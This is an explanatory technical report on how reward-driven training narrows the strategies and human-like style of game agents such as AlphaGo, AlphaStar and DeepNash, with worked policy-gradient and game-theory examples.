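# How Reinforcement Learning Narrows the Strategies and Human Style of Game Agents

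## Copying human players, then training to win

A game agent is a program that chooses its own moves in a game such as Go, chess or the video game StarCraft II. Many of the strongest agents of the past decade were trained in two stages. Researchers first train a neural network on records of human games until it predicts fairly well what a human would do next. They then have it play a very large number of games and adjust it to win more often. The second stage makes the agent stronger, often by a wide margin, but it also tends to leave the agent with fewer openings and plans and a style less like that of the people whose games it learned from.

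Opponents can prepare for an agent that follows the same plan every time. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that human teammates may find agents trained only against themselves hard to understand and coordinate with. Developers of language models also train first on human text and later for reward, and they have seen a similar loss of variety.

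### The two stages

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. In Go, the policy takes in the board position and returns a probability for every legal move. Training a policy to predict the actions in recorded human play is called imitation learning, and the result is called the supervised policy. *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations* (2019) explains that the agent cannot try anything out during this stage because it has only a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and adjusts its policy based on the results.

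The standard example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. Each training step made the move the human had played slightly more probable. On positions outside the training data, the network's most probable move matched the human's 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result by another group.

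For the second stage the team made a copy of this network and let it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training an agent against current or past copies of itself is called self-play. The copy received a reward, which is simply the number that training tries to make as large as possible: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended. The weights ρ then changed according to

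Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where *a* is the move the network made in position *s*, p(a|s) is the probability it gave that move, and *z* is the result of the game. In words, every move of a won game becomes more probable and every move of a lost game less probable. The human games have dropped out of the formula altogether. They survive only in the weights from which the copy started, and nothing in this update pulls the network back towards them. After this training the new network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised one.

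AlphaGo gave the earliest well-known sign of the problem. During a game, it looks ahead with a search procedure, and a policy network suggests which moves to consider. The supervised network lost most of its games against the reinforcement-learned one but was better at suggesting moves for the search. Silver and colleagues thought this was presumably because humans choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning aims for the single best one. Their explanation was a guess, but a plausible one, and later work on other games has had to deal with the same problem.

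The usual measure of variety in a policy's moves is entropy. If a policy gives its possible moves in a position the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy there is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. Four moves at 25% each give two bits. One move at 97% and three at 1% each give about a quarter of a bit. A policy that always makes the same move has an entropy of zero.

Imitation, the first stage, can also narrow an agent's play, because it keeps variety only if the examples contain it. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) used imitation alone to train a language model to play tic-tac-toe and three variants, games small enough that a solver can work out the best moves. When the examples showed one best move per position, the model became more accurate and its entropy fell sharply, in some versions almost to zero. When the examples covered all the best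 moves, the model kept much more of its variety.

Some loss of entropy is the unavoidable price of playing better, since a policy that has learned which moves are bad should stop making them. Sha and colleagues worked out how much. Suppose a position has *n* legal moves of which *k* are best, and a policy plays one of the best moves with probability *p*. The highest entropy it can have is

H_max = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

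where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. With eight legal moves and four equally good best ones, a policy that never errs can still have two bits of entropy, by spreading itself evenly over the four. Most of the models fell well below this ceiling, and they did so early in training, before they had become accurate. These are tiny games, the results come mainly from one model, and the examples came from a solver. Records of human games are kinder in this respect, because different people choose different moves in the same position.

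AlphaGo Zero, the successor of AlphaGo, learned from self-play alone, without human games, according to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021). For the first 30 moves of a game, it draws each move at random, in proportion to how often its search visited each candidate, which produces varied openings. After that it always plays the most-visited move, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The same network can therefore look varied or rigid depending on the rule for choosing moves from its search, which is separate from what the network learned.

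### StarCraft II

Much of the evidence on narrowing comes from StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010. Competitive matches are usually between two players, who each pick one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, with different units, buildings and strategies. Both start with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources that the player uses to make buildings and soldiers. The game runs in real time, and a player who loses every building loses the game. The build order is the sequence in which a player makes the first buildings and units, and it largely commits the player to a plan, such as an early attack or a slow build-up of the economy. No plan beats all the others. Players see only what their own units can see, with the rest of the map hidden by the "fog of war", so they have to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is preparing.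 Blizzard gives each player a match-making rating (MMR), a measure of skill similar to the Elo rating in chess, and uses it to pair opponents and sort players into leagues from Bronze to Grandmaster.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in the same two stages, with many additions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports its ratings on Blizzard's online ladder. After imitation alone, it averaged 3,699 MMR, better than 84% of human players. After reinforcement learning, it reached between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on the race it played, better than 99.8% of them. The supervised agents could already build every unit in the game and played differently from game to game, so training to win could reduce that variety.

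### Three things an agent can lose

People who say an agent has "become narrow" may mean that one policy plays the same way in every game. They may mean that a group of agents, trained separately or side by side, has converged on one way of playing. Or they may mean that the agent no longer plays like a human. These often happen together, but each can happen without the others.

An agent can play with great variety without resembling a human. A program that picks at random among the legal moves has the highest possible entropy, but it doesn't play like a person trying to win. Sha and colleagues used such a player to mark the high-variety, low-skill end of their scale. Strong agents can also drift from human habits. Plaat (2026) recounts in *Learning to Play* that commentators on AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, found a few of its moves highly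 surprising, and some called them beautiful.

An agent can also play like a human without using varied strategies. Many club chess players have opened with the same pawn move for thirty years. A program that faithfully copied one of them would be very human-like but would always open the same way.

A group of agents can also be varied even if each agent plays in only one style. *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) describes three fighting-game agents, Combo, Rushdown and Sweeper, each named for the way it fights. If the developer ships only the one with the best win rate, players lose the other two styles, although no agent has changed. Conversely, a single agent that mixes a dozen openings has plenty of variety, and running a hundred copies of it adds none.

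It can be hard to tell from matches alone whether varied play comes from one agent with many strategies or from several agents that each favour one. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional StarCraft II player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0, and he remarked on the different strategies he had faced in almost every game. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the program in those matches was a mixture of several agents, drawn from a large population that had trained against one another. MaNa may well have faced more than one of them, each with its own favourite plan.

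### What the measures catch and miss

Researchers mostly measure entropy over actions because they can compute it directly from a policy's probabilities, but a strategy spans a whole game. Suppose two agents each make fifty decisions per game. On its first decision, agent A chooses with equal probability between an early attack and a slow economic build-up, then carries out the chosen plan the same way every time. Agent B always follows one plan, but at every decision it chooses with equal probability between two ways of giving the same order. The entropy of a whole game is the sum of the entropies of its decisions, so A has one bit and B has fifty, even though A has two strategies and B has one. Agents like B are plausible, since Vinyals and colleagues point out that distinct actions in StarCraft II can lead to similar or even identical behaviour.

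Comparing the action probabilities of two policies has the same problem. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated football team in which one player stays in the backfield and acts at random. An action-based diversity score comes out high, although the team attacks exactly as before. The paper also compares three routes between opposite corners of a small grid, two along the diagonal and one along the edge. A person would say that the two diagonal routes are the most alike. Some action-based scores rated a diagonal route as equally different from the other diagonal route and from the edge route, and the others rated the two diagonal routes as more different from each other than from the edge route. When Fu and colleagues instead measured the distance between the squares visited, it was 5.7 for the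 two diagonal routes and 11.3 for a diagonal route and the edge route.

Lin's (2025) dissertation, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, surveys ways of measuring playing style. It also measures diversity over trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions. This is closer to what people mean by a strategy, but someone still has to decide how different two games must be to count as distinct.

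A simpler approach is to count things a player would recognise, such as the units an agent builds or the openings it chooses. Vinyals and colleagues tracked how the average number of each unit built by AlphaStar's Protoss agents changed during training. These averages can hide different strategies, though. An agent that builds only Zealots in half its games and only Stalkers in the other half can have the same average as one that builds equal numbers of both every time. Unit counts also leave out timing, so they don't show whether the units were used for an early raid or a late siege.

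Exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain by knowing the agent's strategy and playing the best possible reply to it. It is the measure to use if the worry is that a narrow agent is easy to beat, and a ladder rating cannot replace it. AlphaStar played its rated games under an anonymous account, and Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions do not directly measure how well it would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly. In a game as large as StarCraft II, nobody can compute the best reply, so researchers train an opponent to look for one. If that opponent fails, this is only weak evidence that no strong reply exists. Low exploitability also does not imply variety, since a tic-tac-toe program can make the same sound moves in every game and never lose.

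The usual measure of similarity to human play is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the human played. It is easy to compute and to compare between models, and Jacob and colleagues also rely on it. One drawback is that it treats a near miss as a complete miss. The version of AlphaGo's supervised network that saw only the board and the preceding moves matched the human 55.7% of the time, but the human's move was among its five most probable almost 90% of the time, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017). A bigger problem for this report is that move-matching does not measure variety. If half of all players choose one move in some position and the rest scatter over ten others, a policy that always plays the popular move gets the best possible score, matching half the time, even though its entropy is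 zero.

The remaining option is to ask people, who can notice things that no statistic was designed to measure, such as pointless hesitation or a plan that makes no sense to a person. But there are few human judges, they see few games, and they often know they are judging a program. MaNa said that AlphaStar had used "a very human style of gameplay", but he had played only five games against it and knew it was a program. His remark also comes from DeepMind's own announcement.

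## Why maximizing reward concentrates a policy on few actions

Suppose a StarCraft II agent has learned three plans from human games. It opens with an early attack in 60% of its games, a slow economic build-up in 30% and an air assault in 10%. Against a fixed set of opponents, the early attack wins 52% of the time, the build-up 50% and the air assault 48%. The agent wins 51% of its games if it keeps the human mixture and 52% if it always attacks early. A reward for winning therefore favours dropping the other two plans, even though they are nearly as good.

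### One best action per situation is enough

The same reasoning extends to long games under certain conditions. Theorists model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent sees the complete state and picks an action. The reward and the probabilities of each possible next state depend only on that state and action. In every MDP with finitely many states and actions, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. This result goes back to Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard around 1960.

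When a policy chooses at random among several actions in some state, its expected reward there is a weighted average of the actions' expected rewards, so it cannot exceed that of the best action. Switching to the best action in every state therefore gives a deterministic policy that does at least as well. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) gives a geometric proof. The long-run reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and a linear function on such a solid reaches its maximum at a corner, which corresponds to a deterministic policy.

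The theorem still allows a best policy to be random. If two plans tie for the highest win rate, any mixture of them wins just as often.

This concentration also depends on the agent seeing the full state. Montúfar and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent senses only the walls immediately around it, so two different cells look the same. An agent that always makes the same move in both cells walks in a loop and never reaches the reward. Without memory, the best it can do is choose at random between east and west. If it remembers what it saw earlier, it can work out which cell it is in and no longer needs to randomize.

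The other condition is that the environment stays fixed. A frozen opponent is part of the environment, even if it plays at random, so there is always a deterministic best response to it. An opponent who adapts to the agent's habits breaks this condition, and in games like rock-paper-scissors the agent then needs a mixed strategy. AlphaGo's training fell somewhere in between. Silver and colleagues drew opponents from a pool of past versions of the network and added the current version every 500 updates. Between additions the pool did not change, and the network was learning to beat that particular mixture of opponents.

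### How a two-point edge grows

The theorem describes where training can end up, but not how quickly it gets there. That depends on the update rule. Theorists often study the natural policy gradient, a variant of AlphaGo's update that adjusts for how strongly each weight affects the policy's probabilities. Its simplest setting is a softmax policy, which has one adjustable number per action and gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its number. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that the update then takes a simple form. For a single choice among strategies, it is

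p_new(a) = p_old(a) · exp(η r_a) / Z

where r_a is the average reward of strategy *a* (here its win rate), η is the step size, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same rule for problems in which later rewards count as much as earlier ones, as they do in a game scored only at the end.

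Each update multiplies a strategy's probability by a factor that depends on its win rate. Over many updates the factors compound, and after a total amount of training *t* (the number of updates times the step size) the probabilities are

p_t(a) = p_0(a) · exp(t r_a) / Σ_b p_0(b) · exp(t r_b)

The starting probabilities p_0 are the human shares. With the three plans from above, the formula gives:

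| | Early attack | Build-up | Air assault | Overall win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the plan | 52% | 50% | 48% | | |
| Share at t = 0 (human) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 51.0% | 1.30 bits |
| Share at t = 50 | 82.9% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 51.6% | 0.75 bits |
| Share at t = 100 | 93.4% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 51.9% | 0.37 bits |
| Share at t = 200 | 99.1% | 0.9% | under 0.01% | 52.0% | 0.08 bits |

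By t = 100, for example after a thousand updates with a step size of 0.1, a two-point edge in win rate has almost eliminated the other plans. The agent has lost more than two thirds of its entropy and gained less than one percentage point in its win rate. Only the differences between win rates matter, so the result would be the same if all three plans won ten points more often. Scoring wins as +1 and losses as −1, as AlphaGo's training did, doubles those differences and halves the *t* needed.

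The human shares only give a plan a head start. If the early attack won 48% of its games and the air assault won 52%, the shares at t = 100 would be about 7% for the attack, 27% for the build-up and 66% for the air assault.

*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that no plan's probability drops to exactly zero with any finite step size. Very large steps, though, come close to picking the top-scoring action outright. A plan that starts with zero probability stays there, because the rule only multiplies. A plan that training on human games left with a tiny probability may take a very long time to appear, even if it is the best.

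*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) helps to explain why a policy that starts from human play drifts away from it during training. Each natural policy gradient step chooses the policy that maximizes the step size η times the expected reward, minus a KL penalty for distance from the previous policy. Because the penalty is measured from the previous policy and not the original human one, it keeps each step small but doesn't limit the total drift. A penalty tied to the fixed human policy, or a bonus for entropy, changes what the agent maximizes and can keep it playing a mixture of actions.

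The table assumes that each plan's win rate stays fixed during training. In a real game, an opening's win rate depends on the opponent and on how well the agent plays afterwards, and a neural network uses the same weights in many situations. I would rely on the table for the direction of the change and for the fact that small edges are enough to cause it, but not for its speed.

AlphaGo used the plain policy gradient, which is slower for rare actions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that, for a softmax policy, each action's adjustable number changes in proportion to its probability p(a) times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average. The update includes p(a) because the agent learns about an action only when it tries it. With exact gradients, the policy still ends up at the best action. Its shortfall in reward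 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t updates, while the natural gradient's shrinks exponentially. The starting policy strongly affects how long the plain gradient takes, according to *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025).

### Ties and luck

If an agent has only two openings and they win exactly equally often, the expected update is zero under either rule, so in theory the agent indefinitely keeps playing them in the same proportions as humans.

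In practice the agent estimates win rates from a limited number of games. AlphaGo's training used batches of 128 games. If 64 of those games used each opening and both truly won half the time, the difference between their measured win rates would still have a standard deviation of about nine points, far more than the two-point edge in the example above. Luck will favour each opening about equally often, but the effects need not cancel. Once a lucky run has made one opening more common, the agent tries the other less and has fewer chances to correct the mistake, and nothing in the update restores the other opening's lost share.

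Luck can even make a policy settle on the worse option. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used natural policy gradient to train a policy to choose between an arm that always gave a reward of 1 and an arm that always gave 0. They ran it 100 times, for 200 steps each, at three step sizes. The policy settled on the arm with no reward in 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. This happened because they set the baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward before updating, to −1. Both rewards then counted as better than expected, so whichever arm the agent pulled became more probable. Chung and colleagues call this "committal" behaviour. They also proved that the policy can, with positive probability, choose the worse arm forever. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) extends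 the result to choices among any number of actions.

The usual baseline is the policy's own average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that this baseline can ensure the sampled natural gradient reaches the best action. Silver's team used a baseline of zero in the first round of AlphaGo's training, which is close to the average result when wins count +1, losses −1 and the opponents are about as strong as the agent. Later, using an estimate of the expected result as the baseline gave a small improvement. A good baseline therefore protects the agent from settling on a bad option, but it does much less to preserve equally good alternatives, because losing one does not lower the reward.

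### Rewarding rare outcomes more

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that collapse follows from the objective itself, however well the agent explores. They study the plain gradient for a policy that picks among final outcomes, and prove that for any two outcomes *i* and *j*

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

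where a_i is the advantage of outcome *i*. A popular outcome with a positive advantage gets a larger push than an equally good but rarer one, and the push makes it more popular still.

If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the ratio between their probabilities does not change. Sinha and colleagues write that their argument does not need unequal rewards, but it does need at least one outcome with a lower reward. Suppose two plans always win, a third always loses, and their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. When the losing plan's share has fallen just below 1%, the equation puts the two winners at about 79% and 20%, although they are equally good. The natural gradient would have kept the winners' ratio at five to three, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that collapse does not depend on the optimization algorithm. The paper also claims that the starting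 values decide which outcome takes over. The 2020 convergence result contradicts this for exact gradients and one strictly best outcome. As a second-best outcome takes over, the average reward approaches that outcome's reward, so the second-best outcome's advantage shrinks to zero while the best outcome's advantage stays positive.

The experiments are better evidence of what happens in practice, where training is noisy. The baseline method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts and scores each one against the rest. In a small grid world, two goals gave the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO found both goals early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its attempts reached the 35-path goal, even with an entropy bonus. Sinha and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter language model on puzzles that each have several correct answers, such as finding every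 causal diagram that fits a set of observations. GRPO recovered 16%, 32% and 10% of the correct answers on the three kinds of puzzle.

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it, so rare successes count for more than common ones. In the idealized setting, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In practice, the method estimates that probability by counting how often each outcome appears in the group, and it caps the correction for very rare outcomes. With this method, the model recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of the correct answers. In the grid world, both goals kept a comparable share. On a drug-design task, the method found 1,580 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 418 for an established method, but it found only about 20 on one stricter version of the task.

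None of these tests involved an opponent, and the remedy fits competitive games less well. If three plans had win rates of 52%, 50% and 48%, the agent would end up using them about 35%, 33% and 32% of the time. It would keep all three plans, but its win rate would fall by about two points. A fourth plan that won only 20% of its games would still get a share of about 12%. The agent would also lose the human proportions of 60/30/10, so its play would be more varied but no more human-like. Sinha and colleagues also note that the method does not directly apply to algorithms that learn from value estimates instead of counted outcomes, and that they analyse only rewards given at the end.

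### AlphaGo's two policy networks

This kind of narrowing may be why AlphaGo's search worked better with move suggestions from the supervised network than from the stronger reinforcement-learned one. Without looking ahead, the reinforcement-learned network won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11%.

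The search used by Silver and colleagues adds a bonus to each candidate move's estimated value. The bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. If several moves look equally good, the search tries each roughly in proportion to P. Out of 1,000 tries, a move with a probability of 10% then gets about 100, and a move with 0.3% gets about three. If the second move is the best one, three tries may be too few to show it.

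This fits the team's guess that the supervised network did better because human candidate moves are more varied, although the paper doesn't report how much better it did. Speed can't explain the difference, because the supervised and reinforcement-learned networks had the same structure and ran equally fast. Speed did matter elsewhere in the program, where one version of the supervised network won 69% of its games against the standard version when both played without search, but only 5% inside AlphaGo, because it took more than ten times as long per position. Another possible explanation is that the reinforcement-learned network was less reliable in the unusual positions that search visits but self-play rarely reaches.

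The team still used the reinforcement-learned network to judge positions, by training a separate network to predict the winner of its games. AlphaGo played better with this predictor than with one based on the supervised policy. To make the training positions more diverse, the team let the supervised network play the opening moves, inserted one random move, and had the reinforcement-learned network finish the game.

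## Games that require mixed strategies

A policy that always plays its best move does as well as any other against opponents who don't change how they play, but human opponents usually adapt. If a StarCraft II agent opens with the early attack in 99% of its games, regular opponents will notice, build their defences sooner and remove the small edge that led the agent to favour it. If the agent switched to the slow build-up, they would adapt again. In some games an agent can avoid this problem with a single strategy that works even when opponents expect it, but in others it has to vary its strategy unpredictably.

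### Chess and poker

In a game with perfect information, one player moves at a time and both know the current position and every earlier move. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) gives Go as an example, and chess is another. Working backwards from the end shows that these games have a best strategy that involves no chance. The player making the last move picks the one with the best result. One move earlier, the other player can work out that choice and pick accordingly. Repeating this back to the opening gives a best move for every position. Knowing the strategy in advance doesn't help an opponent, because every move allows for the best possible reply.

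Nobody has computed this strategy for chess or Go, and a program that repeats the same imperfect moves can lose repeatedly to the same line of play. Some randomness is therefore useful in practice, but only because the program makes mistakes.

In poker, where players cannot see each other's cards, even a perfect player has to be unpredictable. Suppose a player can make a final bet of one chip into a pot of one chip, and her hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless. If she bets only her unbeatable hands, her opponent will always fold and she will never win more than the pot. If she also bets every worthless hand, her opponent will always call. Calling risks one chip to win two, so it breaks even when exactly a third of her bets are bluffs. To reach that third, she has to bluff with half of her worthless hands and give up with the other half, even though all her worthless hands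 are equivalent.

The value of a move therefore depends on how often the player would have made it with different hidden cards. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason that picking the move with the highest value works in chess but is not enough here. StarCraft II has the same difficulty, because each player chooses a build order before seeing much of the other's. With hidden information, the backwards argument no longer rules out a mixed best strategy, but the best strategy is not always mixed.

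### A weighted rock-paper-scissors game

In this version of rock-paper-scissors, rock earns 2 points for beating scissors, and the other two wins earn 1. The loser loses the same number of points. The last two columns show each move's average score against two mixed strategies.

| Your move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Against ¼, ½, ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
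| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 | +⅓ | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | −2 | +1 | 0 | −⅓ | 0 |

In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock is worth two points, any other win is worth one, and the loser loses the same amount, a player who chooses all three moves equally often loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock. If R, P and S are the shares of rock, paper and scissors in a player's strategy, then against that player rock earns an average of 2S − P, paper earns R − S and scissors earn P − 2R. At equilibrium all three averages are zero, which happens only when the player chooses rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Paper has the largest share because it beats rock, the move whose wins are worth the most.

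Against this mixture every move, and therefore every mix of moves, earns zero on average. An agent training against it would get the same average reward for always playing rock as for playing the equilibrium, so only chance would change its policy, as with the tied openings in the previous section. The difference appears only against opponents who exploit it, such as one who always plays paper. That opponent wins a point per round from the agent that always plays rock, but on average gains nothing from the agent that plays the equilibrium.

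Therefore, only opponents that punish the wrong mixtures can push an agent towards the right one. Self-play seems to provide such opponents, since the agent's opponent has the same habits as the agent.

### Why self-play goes round in circles

Suppose the agent starts by playing rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, and trains against itself. Rock and paper each earn a quarter of a point on average and scissors loses three quarters, so the agent plays scissors less. Paper then has less to fear from scissors and becomes the most common move, which makes scissors profitable again, and then rock. If the policy changes in very small steps, it eventually returns to its exact starting point. During this cycle, rock and scissors each vary between about 6% and 54%, and paper between about 23% and 77%.

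The policy can't spiral inwards when its updates are very small, because the product R × P × P × S stays constant. The average score in self-play is zero, so the logarithm of each move's share changes at a rate equal to that move's score. The logarithm of the product then changes at the rate (2S − P) + 2(R − S) + (P − 2R), which is always zero. The product is 1/128 at the start and 1/64 at the equilibrium, so the policy never reaches the equilibrium. With updates of ordinary size, each one lowers the product slightly and the circles widen, which brings the agent closer to playing one move at a time.

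The same thing happens in much larger games. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) studied a family of learning rules that includes this one. They proved that in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, if the equilibrium gives every action some probability, almost every learning path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. A developer who ships the latest policy gets whatever phase of the cycle training had reached. That policy may look narrow even though the agent used every strategy many times during training.

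### Averaging over past policies

The average mixture over a full cycle is the equilibrium, even though no single point on the cycle is. Each move ends the cycle with the share it started with, so its scores along the way must have added up to zero. Every move therefore earns zero against the average mixture, and only the equilibrium has that property.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. If both players in the weighted game begin with rock and keep their current move when another is equally good, they play one rock, four papers, four scissors, eight rocks and so on. After 225 rounds, the average is 22% rock, 50% paper and 28% scissors. An opponent could gain about 0.07 points per round against a player who mixed moves in these proportions, down from 0.16 after 49 rounds. But each player's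 latest choice is still a single move, and an opponent who knows it can win every time.

Averaging is harder with neural networks, because storing every past policy takes a lot of memory and averaging the weights of two networks does not average their strategies. Neural Fictitious Self-Play handles this by training two networks. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and the other learns to imitate the average of the agent's past responses. Perolat and colleagues noted in 2020 that in one test the method needed stores of data 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game. AlphaStar's league used prioritized fictitious self-play, a related method that takes fewer resources and trains an agent against a weighted selection of frozen past agents.

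### DeepNash

DeepMind used a different approach for DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, changing the reward so that the latest policy itself converges. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. A player wins by capturing the other's Flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

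Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepNash from random play, without human games and without search. Their method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, repeats three steps:

1. Choose a reference policy and change the reward for every action.
2. Let the agent learn by self-play under the changed reward until its policy stops moving.
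3. Make that policy the new reference, and go back to the first step.

If the agent plays action *a* with probability π(a) and the opponent plays *b* with probability μ(b), the changed reward is

r′ = r − η ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η ln(μ(b) / μ_ref(b))

The agent receives a penalty for playing an action more often than its reference does, and it gains reward when the opponent does the same. Each side's penalty is added to the other's reward, so the game remains zero-sum. The agent's average penalty equals η times the KL divergence between its policy and the reference.

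The fee works like friction. In the unchanged game, the distance between the policy and the equilibrium stays constant as the policy circles. The fee makes the distance to the equilibrium of the changed game shrink exponentially, at a rate set by η. That equilibrium is slightly wrong for the real game, because the fee pulls it towards the reference, and replacing the reference gradually removes the error. In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, with DeepNash's value of η = 0.2 and a reference that starts with equal shares, the policy comes to rest at these points:

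| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference at the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After round 1 | 28.9% | 48.7% | 22.4% |
| After round 2 | 24.9% | 51.1% | 24.0% |
| After round 3 | 24.7% | 50.2% | 25.1% |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 50% | 25% |

A larger η makes each round faster and more stable, but the resting points lie closer to the reference, so the method may need more rounds.

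For Stratego, the team ran 7.21 million updates on 768 games each. Near the end, they trained with a trimmed policy, which drops very unlikely actions and rounds the remaining probabilities to a coarse grid. A neural network of this kind never gives an action zero probability, so without trimming it would still make rare blunders, and an opponent who kept making harmless waiting moves would eventually profit from one. Trimming lowers entropy but keeps the deliberate mixing.

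DeepNash can produce billions of different starting arrangements. It usually protects its Flag with Bombs but sometimes leaves it unprotected. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and co-author of the paper, considers this good for unpredictability. DeepNash also bluffs. In one game it chased a strong enemy piece with a low-ranked Scout as if the Scout were its highest piece, and the opponent lost a Spy trying to capture the Scout.

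DeepNash won at least 97% of its Stratego games against each of eight older programs. On Gravon, an online games site, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people and reached third place. Perolat and colleagues write that it converges to an approximate equilibrium. Checking this directly would require finding a best response, which they say is infeasible in Stratego.

DeepNash's results against human players are weaker than they look. Sokota and colleagues, whose program competes with DeepNash, point out that few strong players still used Gravon by 2022. The opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

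### Later programs for Stratego and poker

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games over three weeks against Ataraxos, the Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues. He could adapt to the program, and he knew that it would not adjust to him. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Its training cost less than $8,000 by the team's estimate, compared with $3 million or more for DeepNash.

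Ataraxos also learns from self-play alone and is also penalized for deviating from a reference, but the reference for its moves never changes. That reference picks a piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The penalty shrinks during training, along with the size of the updates. When the team reduced the penalty too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, but then its entropy collapsed, it stopped learning and it often became easy to exploit. When they reduced it too slowly, the agent stayed weak.

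During play, Ataraxos searches ahead and adjusts its policy before each move, with a similar penalty for departing from the network's own policy. The network alone was rated 2095, and the full search raised the rating to 2218. Without the penalty, the rating with search fell to 1733. The researchers attribute the drop to the search fitting itself to quirks of the network that other opponents do not share.

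Ataraxos's unpredictability did not make it play like a person. Players found its starting arrangements less regular than human ones and its pieces harder to read, and it made some bluffs that humans consider far too risky. The equilibrium requires varied play, but neither the reward nor a random reference includes information about human habits.

In poker, recent self-play programs play competitively without any search. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a gain of 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against Slumbot, a strong older program. For comparison, folding every hand would lose 750. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) reports a gain of 13.5 ± 36.7 over 900,000 hands, which shows no clear difference between the two programs. But a match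 against one fixed program gives little evidence of how exploitable a program is.

Careful regularization may not always be necessary. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play, rewarded only for wins and losses, in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They deployed a running average of the network's weights, which was consistently stronger than the latest weights. Sokota and colleagues found that such an average was as strong or stronger and varied less between training runs. Averaging weights may damp some of the same swings as fictitious play, though it is a different method.

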